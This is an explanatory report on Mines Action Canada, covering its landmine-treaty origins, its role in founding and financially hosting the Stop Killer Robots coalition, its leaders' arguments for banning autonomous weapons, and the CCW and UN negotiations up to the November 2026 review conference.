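# Mines Action Canada and the campaign against killer robots

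## What is Mines Action Canada, and how did it come to co-found Stop Killer Robots?

Mines Action Canada is a small disarmament organisation in Ottawa. Canadian non-governmental organisations (NGOs) formed it in 1994 to work for a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and it has since taken up cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. In October 2012 it joined six other NGOs in founding the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that seeks a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. For years it also managed the coalition's money and personnel, until a Swiss association took over in 2025.

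An autonomous weapons system, which campaigners call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. A remotely piloted armed drone does not count, because the pilot still decides when to fire. The campaign wants states to require meaningful human control, which means that a person understands, decides on and answers for each use of force.

Humanitarian disarmament is an approach to banning weapons based on the harm they do to people, with survivors and civil society taking part. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty whose member states meet in Geneva and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They work by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision. That rule had already shaped the history of landmines, the issue Mines Action Canada began with.

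### The landmine treaty

The founders of Mines Action Canada came from different fields. In a 2013 press release, *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, the organisation described itself as a coalition of over 35 Canadian NGOs working in mine action, peace, development, labour, health and human rights. It remains the Canadian member of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of national groups that each pressed their own government.

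One of the CCW's protocols already restricted how armies could lay landmines. When the member states reviewed the convention in sessions from September 1995 to May 1996, campaigners and some governments wanted a ban, but the consensus rule prevented it. The states settled for an amended protocol with tighter rules, such as a requirement that anti-personnel mines be detectable, and still treated landmines as lawful weapons.

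Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many delegates by asking them to come back by December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. Austria supplied the draft. Governments worked on it in the first half of 1997 and negotiated the final text in Oslo that September, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could veto it. The United States asked for exceptions, did not get them and did not join.

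On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Treaty, in Ottawa. The treaty came out of negotiations known as the Ottawa Process, and it forbids the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Some European states have recently withdrawn from it.

It is hard to say how much Mines Action Canada contributed to this. Its target within the landmine campaign was the Canadian government, which broke the deadlock, so it may have had some influence. But Axworthy made the public challenge, Austria wrote the draft, and the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize went to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines as a whole and its coordinator, Jody Williams. Mines Action Canada's *Biennial Report* for April 2023 to March 2025 calls the organisation "an active member" of the landmine campaign since 1994 and claims no particular part in the treaty.

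Mines Action Canada was a founding member of the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003. Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to go off and remain a danger, much as mines do. States adopted a ban in 2008, again by negotiating outside the CCW. In 2011 Mines Action Canada led the merger of the landmine and cluster munition coalitions, and it still sits on the merged body's governance board.

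These days a large part of its own work is with young people. By March 2025 it had more than 150 Mine Action Fellows, aged 18 to 30, in 50 countries. It trains them, gives some of them small grants and takes groups of them to treaty meetings: 42 went to the Ottawa Treaty's review conference in Cambodia in November 2024. In its 2025 financial year Mines Action Canada spent $360,246 on youth programmes, $203,006 on personnel and $15,383 on the line it labels advocacy. (The accounts carry a plain dollar sign, which for a Canadian organisation probably means Canadian dollars.)

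### Paul Hannon and Erin Hunt

Paul Hannon became executive director in July 1998, seven months after the signing ceremony, and held the post until 2023. He had previously spent fifteen years in Canadian development work, including at Oxfam Canada and the International Development Research Centre, according to his Mines Action Canada biography. He led the 2011 merger and became vice-chair of the merged campaign's governance board. He also sat on the committee that oversees the *Landmine Monitor* and its sister report on cluster munitions, which are annual surveys by civil-society researchers of what states do about these weapons. He was a steering committee member and the treasurer of Stop Killer Robots.

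Erin Hunt, his successor, has done public education on the Ottawa Treaty since 2003, according to the expert directory Interview Her. Before joining Mines Action Canada, she worked on victim assistance for landmine survivors in Uganda. The organisation's 2014 press releases list her as its program officer. She was a senior researcher for the two Monitor reports for two years, covering casualties and help for survivors. In 2017, she was on the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' negotiating team for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, where she worked on help for victims, environmental clean-up and international assistance.

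### New York and London

Others warned about armed robots before Mines Action Canada did. Roboticists, philosophers, lawyers and other specialists set up the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. Jody Williams, by then at the Nobel Women's Initiative, called for a ban in an April 2011 article. The Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi (now PAX) published a report on drones and robots a month later, and Article 36, a British NGO that works on the harm weapons do, called for a ban in March 2012. The 2013 launch release credits these groups with that work, but its entry for Mines Action Canada mentions only landmines and cluster munitions.

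The founding meeting took place in New York on 19 October 2012. According to the release, representatives of seven of the nine NGOs on the steering committee established the campaign there, but the release does not identify the seven. Their names appear in Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*, a retrospective from late 2013:

- the International Committee for Robot Arms Control
- Article 36
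- Human Rights Watch
- IKV Pax Christi
- Mines Action Canada
- the Nobel Women's Initiative
- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs

Mines Action Canada took part in the founding, so it is accurate when it calls itself a co-founder. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, soon joined the committee, bringing it to nine organisations.

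Many of the people involved already knew each other from the earlier bans. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch chaired the merged landmine and cluster munition campaign, and Hannon sat on its board. Goose's colleague Mary Wareham had worked on both treaties. Thomas Nash of Article 36 had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition from 2004 to 2011, and Richard Moyes, also of Article 36, had co-chaired it. Neither account of the New York meeting records who invited whom, but it seems likely that Mines Action Canada joined the campaign against killer robots through longtime colleagues and offered its experience of treaty campaigns.

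In November 2012, a month after the meeting, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which Stop Killer Robots describes as the first detailed NGO report on the weapons. The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, with a news conference and, at lunchtime, a talking "friendly" robot in Parliament Square. The day before, the steering committee held a conference for campaigners. About 60 people from 33 NGOs attended, according to the release, or about 65 from 30, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*.

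The new coalition called for a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, which states would enact by treaty and in their national laws before the weapons came into wide use. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told the press that the subject was computer-directed weapons, not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots". The coalition has since changed its wording and now seeks a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons systems, although the *Biennial Report* still describes it as calling for a pre-emptive ban.

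Mines Action Canada was one of four national NGOs on the nine-member steering committee, the campaign's main decision-making body. The other three were Article 36, the Japanese association and IKV Pax Christi, and the remaining five members were international NGOs. Human Rights Watch provided the coordinator, Wareham. The launch release quotes Hannon, but the nine spokespeople available to journalists all came from Human Rights Watch, Article 36, the robot arms control committee and the Nobel Women's Initiative. Mines Action Canada's larger contribution was to help run the coalition, out of public view.

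### The host in Ottawa

For its first five years the campaign had no dedicated staff, and Wareham ran it as an employee of Human Rights Watch. It was also not a legal entity, so it could not readily open a bank account, sign a contract or employ anyone. Unregistered coalitions of NGOs usually solve this problem with a fiscal and legal sponsor, an incorporated organisation that receives money and takes on legal obligations for them. Mines Action Canada, a Canadian non-profit corporation, was the campaign's sponsor.

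The arrangement existed by 2018, but exactly when it began is unclear. Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), which runs to March 2019, names Mines Action Canada as the sponsor but gives no start date. There had been little money to administer until then. The same report lists two earlier foundation grants of $25,000 each, from the 2015 and 2017 financial years, and a first government contribution of €6,500, from Austria, in September 2018.

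In June 2018 the campaign hired a project officer, Isabelle Jones, and based her at Mines Action Canada, where she handled finance, administration and logistics. Several anonymous donors then began to give through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva, and the campaign raised its whole budget for 2019, which it put at 1.2 million US dollars or Swiss francs. The foundation passed the donations to the campaign's bank account at Mines Action Canada, and the campaign's treasurer oversaw them.

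Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022) contains accounts for two of these years. Revenue was 1,382,708 in the year to March 2020 and 1,164,929 in the year to March 2021, with no currency specified. Almost all of it came from foundations. Human Rights Watch separately sponsored a programme for charitable giving, but online donations were tiny ($670 in the second year), so most of the coalition's income went through Ottawa.

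Two of the campaign's largest expenses in the year to March 2021 were its outreach team (380,578) and support for national, regional and thematic campaigning (428,660). The staff grew to eight during 2021, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024). From 2018, the campaign also ran a small grants programme that funded member organisations' work in their own countries, such as parliamentary briefings, translations, research papers and street actions. In its first year, three rounds of grants supported 69 projects in 34 countries. The later sums come from the 2021 report and from Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022* (2024), *Annual Report 2023* (2024) and *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

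| Year (April to March) | Small grants | Member organisations | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | $417,000 | 183 | 66 |
| 2022–23 | $309,200 | 232 | 70 |
| 2023–24 | $224,900 | 253 | 70 |
| 2024–25 | $232,280 | 274 | 71 |

The grants fell by almost half between the first and third of these years while the membership grew by more than a third, so each member could expect much less.

As the coalition's host, Mines Action Canada recorded spending $1,961,894 on Stop Killer Robots in its 2024 financial year and $1,834,096 in 2025, about three-quarters of its total spending. That left roughly $670,000 a year for all its other work. Its income from foundations, $1,963,672 and $2,050,000 in the same two years, was close to what it spent on Stop Killer Robots, as one would expect if most of that income was the coalition's money passing through. The totals therefore overstate Mines Action Canada's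 own size by a factor of nearly four.

Mines Action Canada held the account but did not lead the campaign. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until March 2021. Article 36 then took over, with Richard Moyes as coordinator, until he stepped down in January 2024. Members of the steering committee jointly supported the staff for the following year. Nicole van Rooijen, previously of the International Committee of the Red Cross, became executive director in January 2025 and leads the coalition from Geneva. Throughout, Mines Action Canada had a say in strategy as one member of the steering committee.

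### The handover

The coalition incorporated an association in Switzerland in 2023 but left it dormant through 2024, with no funds or staff. The association began operating in August 2025. In Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, van Rooijen describes a transition from Mines Action Canada, which had managed the coalition's "financial and human resources responsibilities", to an independent secretariat in Geneva. The coalition now describes itself as fully autonomous legally, administratively and financially. A Swiss firm, RSM, does its accounts. By the end of December 2025, the association had taken in about 1.2 million Swiss francs and had a surplus of about 735,000.

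Geneva was a practical choice. The CCW talks take place there, and the coalitions against nuclear weapons and against landmines and cluster munitions both have their operational base in the city.

Stop Killer Robots had 301 member organisations in 76 countries at the end of 2025, up from 48 in 23 countries in November 2013. Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018) lists eleven members, the original nine plus Amnesty International and SEHLAC, a Latin American network. The Nobel Women's Initiative left the committee in December 2020 and Pugwash in August 2021, and the Japanese association and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom have since left too. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* lists twelve committee members in autumn 2026, including newer members such as Privacy International, Norwegian People's Aid and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International.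 Five of the original nine remain: Human Rights Watch, Article 36, PAX, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and Mines Action Canada.

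## Why do Paul Hannon and Erin Hunt want autonomous weapons banned?

Hannon's case grew out of his work on landmines. In an essay that Mines Action Canada published on 23 April 2013, the day of the London launch, he wrote that states had banned landmines only after armies had used them widely enough to cause a global crisis. The treaty was working, but clearing the mines had taken a great deal of money and effort and was not finished. Armies had used cluster munitions less widely before the 2008 ban, so he called that agreement "very much a preventive treaty", although there was still land to clear and victims to help.

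Hannon next argued that governments could see autonomous weapons coming. He wrote that China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were designing them, and that states should ban them before anyone used them.

This conclusion follows only if the new weapons would do comparable harm. Hannon thought they would, mainly because they resembled landmines and cluster munitions. People had sometimes called the landmine the "perfect soldier", yet a mine cannot tell a child from a combatant. In his account, mines and cluster munitions were indiscriminate because nobody controlled whom they hit, or when, after soldiers had planted or fired them. People would also lose that control after deploying a robot that picked its own targets. He added that all technology fails sometimes, and that dictators, terrorists and criminals would get the weapons too.

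The comparison with mines is imperfect. A mine is indiscriminate because it detects little more than pressure or a pull on a tripwire, but a weapon with cameras and recognition software might be able to tell a child from a soldier. Hannon made a better argument in his 2016 opening statement to the CCW meeting in Geneva, which Mines Action Canada published. He said factory robots work well because their surroundings are predictable, while driverless cars need more testing because streets are less predictable. Combat is the least predictable setting, he argued, so weapons there would be "much more prone to failure".

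Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so unpredictability alone no longer looks like a permanent barrier. But other road users rarely try to fool the car. Noel Sharkey warned in the launch release, which Mines Action Canada posted, that an enemy can hack, jam or spoof a computer-controlled weapon.

Hannon also told the Geneva meeting that a ban would not hold back useful research. A robotics executive had said at a workshop the week before that no other product needs a function for deciding whether to kill. That is probably true of the decision itself, but the technology leading up to it, such as recognising and tracking objects, has many civilian and military uses. A state could develop this technology lawfully and add the last step in software, so a ban would restrict researchers little but be hard to enforce.

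### The blinding-laser precedent

Mines Action Canada found a precedent in the CCW for states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. Its memorandum to delegates, *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), describes how states agreed to ban blinding lasers in October 1995, at the same review conference where they failed to ban landmines.

Sweden had raised the subject of blinding lasers in the mid-1970s but won little support, because governments disagreed about whether anyone would build such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and Human Rights Watch published two reports in 1995. Some states, above all the United States, feared that a ban would also cover other military lasers, such as those that guide weapons. Sweden and its allies therefore limited the ban to anti-personnel weapons, and the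 states they expected to object stayed silent. According to the memorandum, the protocol halted American and Chinese work on blinding lasers, and nobody has used one in a conflict.

Other advocates also rely on the example of the laser ban. Human Rights Watch uses it in its own memorandum to CCW delegates, *Precedent for Preemption*. The ICRC (2026) still cites the ban, along with the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration against certain exploding bullets, as a measure that prevented suffering before it happened.

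However, the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is narrower than the ban the campaign wanted. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but it does not forbid them to develop or produce such lasers. For other laser systems, it requires only precautions against blinding people.

A blinding laser also has one recognisable purpose, whereas autonomy is a general capability that engineers can build into a drone, a missile or a gun turret, sometimes by changing only the software. The same drone might choose its own target one day and wait for an operator the next. Armies had little need for blinding lasers, but they have strong reasons to want autonomy because it lets a weapon keep working when an enemy jams its radio link and react faster than a person can. The memorandum says that states put military considerations aside in 1995,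 but it also says that they narrowed the ban to meet a military objection.

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 article. According to *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary by Rosert's Hamburg research institute, IFSH, they argue that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category, the way they have banned other weapons. They would instead require meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target. The laser protocol is still evidence that the CCW can ban a weapon early, if the ban lets armies keep most of what they value.

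### The four launch arguments

The coalition gave four arguments against the weapons in its launch release. It said that robots would lack the human judgement the laws of war require, that it would be unclear who was responsible for their mistakes, that they could start an arms race, and that they could make governments more willing to go to war.

The argument from judgement rests on international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from soldiers and avoid disproportionate civilian harm. The coalition said that a machine could not understand context well enough to do this. Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who supported a ban, described the opposing view in *Keep killer robots fictional*. He wrote that proponents of autonomous weapons expect robots to behave better than soldiers because robots do not suffer from bias, exhaustion or a desire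 for revenge.

On an undated page, Mines Action Canada reports that legal and technical experts think it "simply impossible" for autonomous weapons to follow the law. This argument is risky because better sensors and software could prove it wrong. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that if campaigners object to the weapons for being unable to tell civilians from combatants, weapons that can do so become acceptable. They advise campaigners to put human dignity first.

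The coalition now makes that argument too. Stop Killer Robots' *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025) describes autonomous attacks on people as "digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data that others then use to harm them. This objection applies to attacks on soldiers as well as civilians, however accurate the weapon is. But if machines killed fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers do, a ban for the sake of dignity would mean accepting some extra deaths. It is also hard to say how much dignity a person keeps when a distant pilot watching a screen drops the bomb.

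The coalition asked whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer would be held accountable for an unlawful attack. Holding the commander responsible, as with any other weapon, is reasonable when the commander could foresee what the weapon would hit. It seems unfair when the weapon has searched a wide area for days and struck something nobody expected. The accountability argument is therefore strong against unpredictable systems, but much weaker against one that a crew switches on for ten minutes over empty sea.

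Speakers at a 2015 panel at the University of Ottawa, where Hannon appeared with Kerr and Mary Wareham, said that no country could keep the technology to itself, and that hostile states and criminals would soon have it. They were answering sceptics of the arms-race argument, who might object that a ban restrains only the states that obey it. The speakers' reply gives even a leading military power a reason to want limits, but not a reason to stop first, so the argument depends on rivals joining the same treaty.

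The last argument is that governments will fight more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers. One objection is that saving soldiers' lives is a good thing, and a student put a version of this to Sharkey at Northeastern University. *The humanitarian case against killer robots* (2013) records his answer: he did not mind protecting soldiers, but the robots "might lead to more battles than you want to be in". He may be right, but the same reasoning applies to remotely piloted drones, which the campaign does not seek to ban.

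### Hunt on gender and bias

In *Why 'killer robots' are neither feminist nor ethical* (OpenCanada, 2019), Hunt argued that AI systems absorb prejudice from their training data and from the narrow group of people who build them. She cited an estimate that women made up only 12 percent of leading machine-learning researchers. Some systems fail to identify people of colour, especially dark-skinned women, and a weapon with the same fault would attack the wrong people. Men would be in danger too, because armed forces already target some of them by gender, age and location. Canada's government described its foreign policy as feminist and promoted ethical AI, so she thought it should oppose autonomous weapons.

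In the 2020 post *Killer robots, feminism… and a feminist foreign policy?*, Hunt argues that rape in war is mostly a tactic for asserting power and shaming a population, and that nothing would stop a force from using a machine for the same purpose. Hunt is responding to some proponents' claim that autonomous weapons would protect women because "robots won't rape".

Developers could address the point about bias by measuring a system's errors for different groups and correcting them, which may be easier than ridding soldiers of prejudice. Hunt's point about men is harder to address this way, because a system could correctly identify every man of fighting age in a district and still select people who had done nothing, simply because they fit the profile.

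Hunt's 2019 article also cited public opinion. In an Ipsos poll conducted for the coalition in 26 countries in December 2018, 61 percent of respondents opposed the weapons and 22 percent supported them. In Canada, 60 percent were opposed and 15 percent in favour, and 67 percent of the opponents said one reason was that machines should not be allowed to kill. Such polls have some legal relevance because the Martens Clause, a passage found in several treaties on war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Mines Action Canada's laser memorandum had argued that public revulsion can justify a ban.

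### Targeting software in Gaza

In April 2024 Hunt wrote an article for Mines Action Canada about Lavender, an AI system that Israel was using to identify people as targets in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine and Local Call. She said that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. The software lists people who fit a profile, and military personnel then choose whom to attack and use conventional weapons. She compared its work to an intelligence officer's.

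Having people involved did not prevent enormous harm, and Hunt wrote that "civilians are dying because of human decisions". Hunt quoted the magazine's Israeli sources, who said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative on the list, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked when listed people returned home, and the army then bombed the houses, often with unguided bombs.

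This is awkward for a campaign against autonomous weapons, because a ban would not have covered Lavender. Brianna Rosen, a policy researcher, told Responsible Statecraft that the debate had long focused on "the wrong question" while AI became pervasive in war.

The standard of meaningful human control applies more widely than the ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* also says the software is not an autonomous weapon, but warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendation. Hunt recalled that campaigners had long warned about systems that give a person only seconds to confirm a target. Someone who approves a name that quickly understands little about the decision. She thought states might choose to include such software in their discussions.

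### From "ban" to "prohibit and regulate"

When Hannon called for a pre-emptive ban in 2013, he could say that nobody had used the weapons. That is now difficult to maintain. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots*, some autonomous weapons have existed for years, though armies have used them only in limited ways and places. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, although it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode. Mines Action Canada's undated page still says that fully autonomous weapons "have not yet been used in conflict", but the page is probably several years old, since it lists only 180 member organisations in the coalition.

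Stop Killer Robots changed its wording at least as early as November 2019, when it published *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a proposal written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The proposal combined a general duty to keep meaningful human control with prohibitions on some weapons and rules for the use of others, according to the clinic's *Clinic, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Propose Elements of a New Treaty*. The coalition's 2021 guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots*, also called for both prohibitions and regulation. By 2024, the coalition was calling this a "two-tier" approach in its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General*.

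Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* gives the current version. Its definition now covers any weapon that applies force to a target on the basis of sensor data, which, read literally, would include a landmine. The coalition would ban two groups within this class:

- weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, for example because nobody can limit where or for how long they operate
- weapons that target people, even under human control

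Users of all other autonomous weapons would have to understand both the system and the setting. A navy could probably keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, as long as its crew understood both.

This demand is more modest and more practical than the 2013 call for a comprehensive ban. It largely answers Rosert and Sauer's objection, and it resembles the laser protocol, which bans one kind of weapon and requires precautions with others. Mines Action Canada still uses the phrase "pre-emptive ban", but in her 2024 article Hunt asks for a law that prohibits autonomous weapons and ensures human control, so the old phrase is more likely a habit than a sign of disagreement.

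A ban before any use at all may no longer be possible. Hannon's argument could still hold, because he called the cluster munition treaty preventive even though armies had already used the weapon. States could still act before machines that hunt people become common, but the case weakens as armies come to rely on them. In 2014, iNFOnews' *Keep autonomous killing machines off the battlefield, activist group says* reported Hannon's warning that it is much harder to get the genie back into the bottle. By November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* was warning of civilians "dangerously exposed to rapidly advancing military technologies". If the delay continues, states would have to agree to give up weapons their armies already own, as the Ottawa Treaty's members did.

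## What has it sought at the United Nations, and why might a treaty be made elsewhere?

Mines Action Canada has mostly pursued a treaty through the CCW, whose member states held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. It first asked them to set up a formal working group, and they did. It then asked them to negotiate a treaty, but they have not begun. In November 2026 they again put off deciding whether to negotiate, and Hannon concluded that a treaty would have to be made outside the CCW.

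### Ten years of requests in Geneva

CCW members hold a review conference about every five years. At the 2016 conference, Mines Action Canada asked them to create a Group of Governmental Experts, a formal working group open to all member states. It argued that if states waited until everyone understood every aspect of the subject, they would lose the chance to prevent harm. States agreed to set up the group, but others had recommended it before Mines Action Canada did, so the organisation's influence was probably small.

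The group first met in November 2017, after states had cancelled an August session for lack of money. In a statement that Mines Action Canada published, Hunt, then programme coordinator, complained about the lost week and asked delegates to make sure the talks continued in 2018. She said the talks had to keep up with the technology, which was advancing rapidly.

Some delegations said they were still unsure what an autonomous weapon was. Hunt replied that they did not need specific definitions yet. Hannon said in a March 2019 statement that states had learned from the cluster munition ban to leave definitions until negotiations (Mines Action Canada, 2019). In a later speech by video link from Ottawa, probably in 2020, he added, according to Mines Action Canada's text, that the protocol on blinding lasers never defines a laser weapon.

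This is sensible advice about procedure, because a government that doesn't want a treaty can prolong a debate about definitions for years. But the laser example is weaker than Hannon suggested, because autonomous weapons lack the single purpose that identifies a blinding laser. Negotiators would have to decide early whether they were discussing missile-defence guns or drones that keep operating after losing their radio link.

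In 2019 Hannon thought states could agree on new law by 2020, and he asked them to approve negotiations that November, but they did not. In both the 2019 speech and the later one he said it was time to negotiate a treaty "either here or elsewhere", so the organisation was already willing to seek one outside the CCW.

Hunt was more diplomatic in September 2025, when she spoke to the expert group as Mines Action Canada's executive director. She backed a joint call by 42 states to turn the discussions into negotiations, and said it was up to states whether the path "goes through the CCW or another body".

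### Is existing law enough?

Governments that oppose a treaty often say that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, as it covers every weapon. They point to weapons reviews, in which states check whether a new weapon would break international law. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews, and the British NGO Article 36 is named after it.

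Mines Action Canada supports these reviews and wants them to be stricter and more open, but thinks they are insufficient. In 2016 it said that the duty to conduct them does not cover weapons for policing, border control or crowd control, and that a legal review cannot settle whether the public would accept a machine that kills without human control. In 2017 Hunt asked how reviewers would detect bias in training data, and how they could vouch for a system that kept learning after they approved it.

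In a 2019 speech, Hannon answered the claim that existing law is sufficient for autonomous weapons with the history of cluster munitions. For years, he said, a few states in the CCW had insisted the same about those weapons. The states that disagreed negotiated a ban elsewhere, and by his count 120 had joined it. Some of them had bought and even used cluster munitions, presumably, he said, after a review had found them lawful, though states do not publish their reviews. They later accepted that they needed a new treaty. Since cluster munitions are much simpler than autonomous weapons, he found it hard to see how the old law could be enough for autonomous weapons.

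The example shows that governments can be persuaded to give up this position, but not that the old law was inadequate, because the same governments might have stopped using cluster munitions by applying it more strictly. The weapon's technical complexity also had little to do with their change of mind, which came after decades of civilian casualties, a record that autonomous weapons do not yet have.

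Hunt's question about learning systems is harder to answer, and it is part of a more general gap in existing law. Commanders are required to spare civilians, but the law does not specify how long a machine may search for targets unattended or how much the commander must know about what it will hit. The expert group's draft text was meant to fill this gap. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the version under discussion that September called for limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Under that version, only a human should be able to change the system's targets, and users should be able to switch it off.

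### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no state has a veto there. Its resolutions do not bind governments, but it can convene treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban that Hunt worked on.

In December 2023, 152 states voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which requested a report from the Secretary-General. A second resolution, in December 2024, arranged informal consultations in New York. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it did not order negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. Those states could not have vetoed the resolution, so the sponsors presumably preferred a weaker text with more votes.

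At least 96 states took part in the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, and most of them wanted a binding treaty, according to *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The meeting gave governments that do not attend the Geneva talks a chance to speak, and it allowed a wider discussion. The coalition Stop Killer Robots said in its closing-day statement, *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025), that autonomy in weapons would affect policing and border control as well as war, the concern Mines Action Canada had raised in 2016.

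Mines Action Canada seems to have let the Stop Killer Robots coalition speak for it in New York. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Stop Killer Robots as a speaker in four sessions and also lists several of its members, but not Mines Action Canada under its own name. In October 2025, Hunt addressed the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, but she spoke for the Cluster Munition Coalition (Mines Action Canada, 2025).

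The Assembly passed its third resolution, number 80/57, on 1 December 2025, with 164 votes in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record. Campaigners often cite these large majorities, but the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asks for little. It calls on CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", and it says that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. A government could vote for this without wanting a treaty, let alone one outside the CCW.

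Support has grown slightly since. In November 2025, 156 states voted in favour in the First Committee, where each resolution gets its first vote, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reported that 163 states voted there for that year's resolution on 29 October 2026.

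### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", ran out in 2026. By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group agreed on a text in early September. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Nicole van Rooijen accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

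The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, which would produce a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first morning in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates met informally all week, according to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency quoted in Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Still, 98 states had backed a legally binding instrument by midweek, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

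The most detailed account of the bargaining comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and some of what he describes happened behind closed doors. Rauf's account agrees with his on the main points. The wording changed as follows:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
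| Early in the week | "negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
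| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last hours, and its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States had helped weaken the text earlier in the week. Delegates also reopened the argument about existing law. Under one version, the new document would mainly "clarify" or "codify" current rules and add others only "where necessary".

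The change of noun probably matters more than the change of verb, which got most of the press coverage. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. A protocol to the CCW would also have been binding, whereas an "instrument" could be a political declaration. The states that wanted a treaty had given up the word "protocol" by two o'clock, before Russia made its final objections.

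The talks will now run through 2027 and 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Her praise has some basis, since the expert group's old task was to list elements of an instrument and its new one is to write the instrument. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

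Hannon responded the same day in a comment under Løvold's article. He wrote that the CCW has achieved "nothing of substance since 1995", the year of the laser protocol, because any one state has a veto. He thought there were still ways to get a treaty, "but they do not lead through the CCW". His assessment is a little harsh, because members tightened the landmine rules in 1996 and agreed on a protocol about unexploded munitions in 2003. He was speaking for himself, no longer for Mines Action Canada, and Hunt's 2025 statement had left the choice of forum open.

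### The case for a standalone treaty

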